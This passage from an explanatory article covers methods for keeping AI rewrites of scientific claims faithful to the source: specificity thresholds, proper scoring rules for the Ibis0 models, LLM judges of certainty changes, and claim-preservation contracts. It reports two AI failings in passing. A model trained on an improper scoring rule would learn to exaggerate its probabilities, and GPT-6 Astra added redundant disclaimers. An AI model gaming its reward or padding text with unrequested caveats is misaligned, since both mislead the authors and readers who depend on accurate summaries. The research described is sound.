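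The program also needs a threshold for the share of the model's answers that a claim must cover, which determines how vague the claim will be. Jiang and colleagues try different thresholds on questions with known answers and keep only those for which a statistical test rejects the possibility that the error rate is above a chosen limit. This guarantees, with high probability, that the average error rate stays below the limit, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Any particular claim may still be false.

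They then trained a model to rewrite claims in this way directly, and report that a model with 7 billion parameters could beat GPT-4o on factual accuracy by giving less specific answers. This result illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and specificity more than it shows that their model is better, because less specific answers are easier to get right. One of the researchers checked about 50 rewritten claims and found that most covered the intended answers, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91.

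This approach suits scientific claims in one respect, because it changes what a sentence asserts. For example, "the drug lowered relapse in these patients" could become "patients on the drug relapsed less often", which the study supports without a hedge like "may".

But making a scientific claim "less specific" can weaken or strengthen it, depending on what the term means. Jiang and colleagues define a less specific claim as one that is true in more possible situations, so it is always safer than the original. In everyday language, "the drug lowers relapse" is also less specific than "the drug lowered relapse in 1,200 patients over 65", but it claims far more. A rewriter that learned to drop details would produce the overgeneralizations that Peters and Chin-Yee found. This problem is less likely to arise with answers to factual questions, which Jiang and colleagues worked with.

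### Training on a scoring rule

Igoe and colleagues trained a model to judge evidence better, using the biological hypotheses in their EDB-Bio benchmark. For stating a probability p that a hypothesis is true, the model receives this reward:

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

The squared term is the error that the Brier score averages, with an outcome of 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose that, among hypotheses with evidence like this, a share q is true. The average reward for always answering p is then:

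average reward = q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The model can't change q, so its answer affects only (p − q)². This term is smallest when p equals q, so the honest probability gets the highest average score. If 30% of such hypotheses are true, answering 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, answering 0.5 scores 0.75 and answering 0 scores 0.70. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

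Some rules that look just as reasonable encourage exaggeration. Suppose the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between p and the outcome. For a hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true, answering 0.3 would earn 0.58 on average, while answering 0 would earn 0.70. A model trained on that rule would learn to answer 0 for every hypothesis with less than a 50% chance of being true.

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and called them Ibis0. Two write their probability as text and learned from the reward above. The third produces the probability directly and learned from cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule.

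| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Ibis0, number only |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.177 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.752 | 0.820 |

The versions that write their probability were the best calibrated, with stated probabilities differing from actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average. Reasoning before answering didn't improve the trained model's results.

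The comparison favours Ibis0 because Claude had no practice on the benchmark. Part of what Ibis0 learned may be that half of the hypotheses are true. The researchers also trained a version on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. It still gave probabilities of roughly the right size, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. This kind of training may therefore have to cover each field separately.

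Ibis0 also gives only a probability, and nobody has shown that a model trained this way would choose better verbs. A convention such as GRADE could turn some probabilities into words, but "suggests" and "shows" describe how far a study supports a claim, so choosing between them requires an estimate of how much the study changed the claim's probability. If a drug had an 80% chance of working both before and after a study, neither verb would fit.

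One way to train a model's wording would be to have it describe a study's finding in a sentence, ask readers how strongly the study supports the claim, and reward the model when their answers match the actual strength of the evidence. This would require studies where that strength is known, such as draws from urns or simulated trials. If other models acted as the readers, the trained model could learn their quirks instead of good wording.

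Belem and colleagues propose training models more directly on rewriting, either with examples that preserve certainty or with a penalty for changing it, but they did not test either approach. Such training would target faithfulness to the source, so a model that learned it perfectly would also preserve any overstatements in the source.

### Checking each edit

A program can also check a rewrite after the model has produced it. Belem and colleagues suggest generating several versions of a sentence and rejecting any that change its certainty. They did not try this, but their early tests of a language model as the judge give some idea of how well it might work. The judge detected 91 of 100 increases in certainty that another model had introduced for the test, and 99 of 100 reductions. For 100 pairs of equal certainty, it found no difference in 62, wrongly reported a change in 13, and gave conflicting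 answers in 25 when the order of the texts was reversed.

An editing tool could accept a rewrite when the judge finds no difference, reject it when the judge finds a change, and send it to the author when the judge's answers conflict. The table applies the judge's rates to 100 hypothetical rewrites, 40 of which change the certainty.

| Rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | Referred to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
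| 60 faithful | 37 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 strengthened | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 20 weakened | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Almost all the accepted rewrites would be faithful, and the author would have to review 16 sentences instead of 100. Real results would probably be worse, because the deliberate edits often added obvious words like "definitely", and a model's accidental changes can be subtler. The judge also checks only certainty, so the tool would need separate checks for scope and cause.

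Rudkin proposes that authors decide in advance which changes an editor may make. His "claim-preservation contract" is a short record of what a paper may and may not claim. For the invented drug study, it could contain the following:

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authorised claim | Patients on the drug relapsed less often. |
| Prohibited claim | The drug lowers relapse. |
| Limit of the inference | The study found an association and did not identify a cause. |
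| Required qualification | Doctors, not the researchers, decided who took the drug. |
| Fixed terms | "Relapse" and "readmission" are different outcomes. |

An editor or a model can then make any change that leaves these entries intact. If a revision replaces "relapsed less often" with "the drug lowers relapse", the author rejects it or deliberately reopens the contract, for example because of a new analysis. The required qualification stays even when someone asks for shorter text, and the limit still applies when a journal prefers bold claims. Rudkin has not tested whether the contract improves papers.

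Rudkin also argues that adding "may" doesn't fix a causal claim that the study can't support. This conflicts with Li's framework, which allows "the drug may have lowered relapse" because the data don't rule that out. Li is right about the sentence's literal meaning, but Rudkin's rule is probably safer for an abstract, where readers could take "may" as a sign that the study tested for a cause.

A contract could also limit excessive caution. The disclaimers GPT-6 Astra added were often true but redundant, and comparing texts alone doesn't show which of them a paper needs. If the author has listed the required qualifications, an editing tool can keep those and flag any others.

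Referring a disputed claim to the author works only when the author is available. A chatbot summarising someone else's paper can't ask the scientists what they meant, so if a claim fails the check, the chatbot should use the paper's own wording. Each check should compare the claim with the original text, because a tool that compared each paraphrase only with the previous one might miss a gradual change in meaning.
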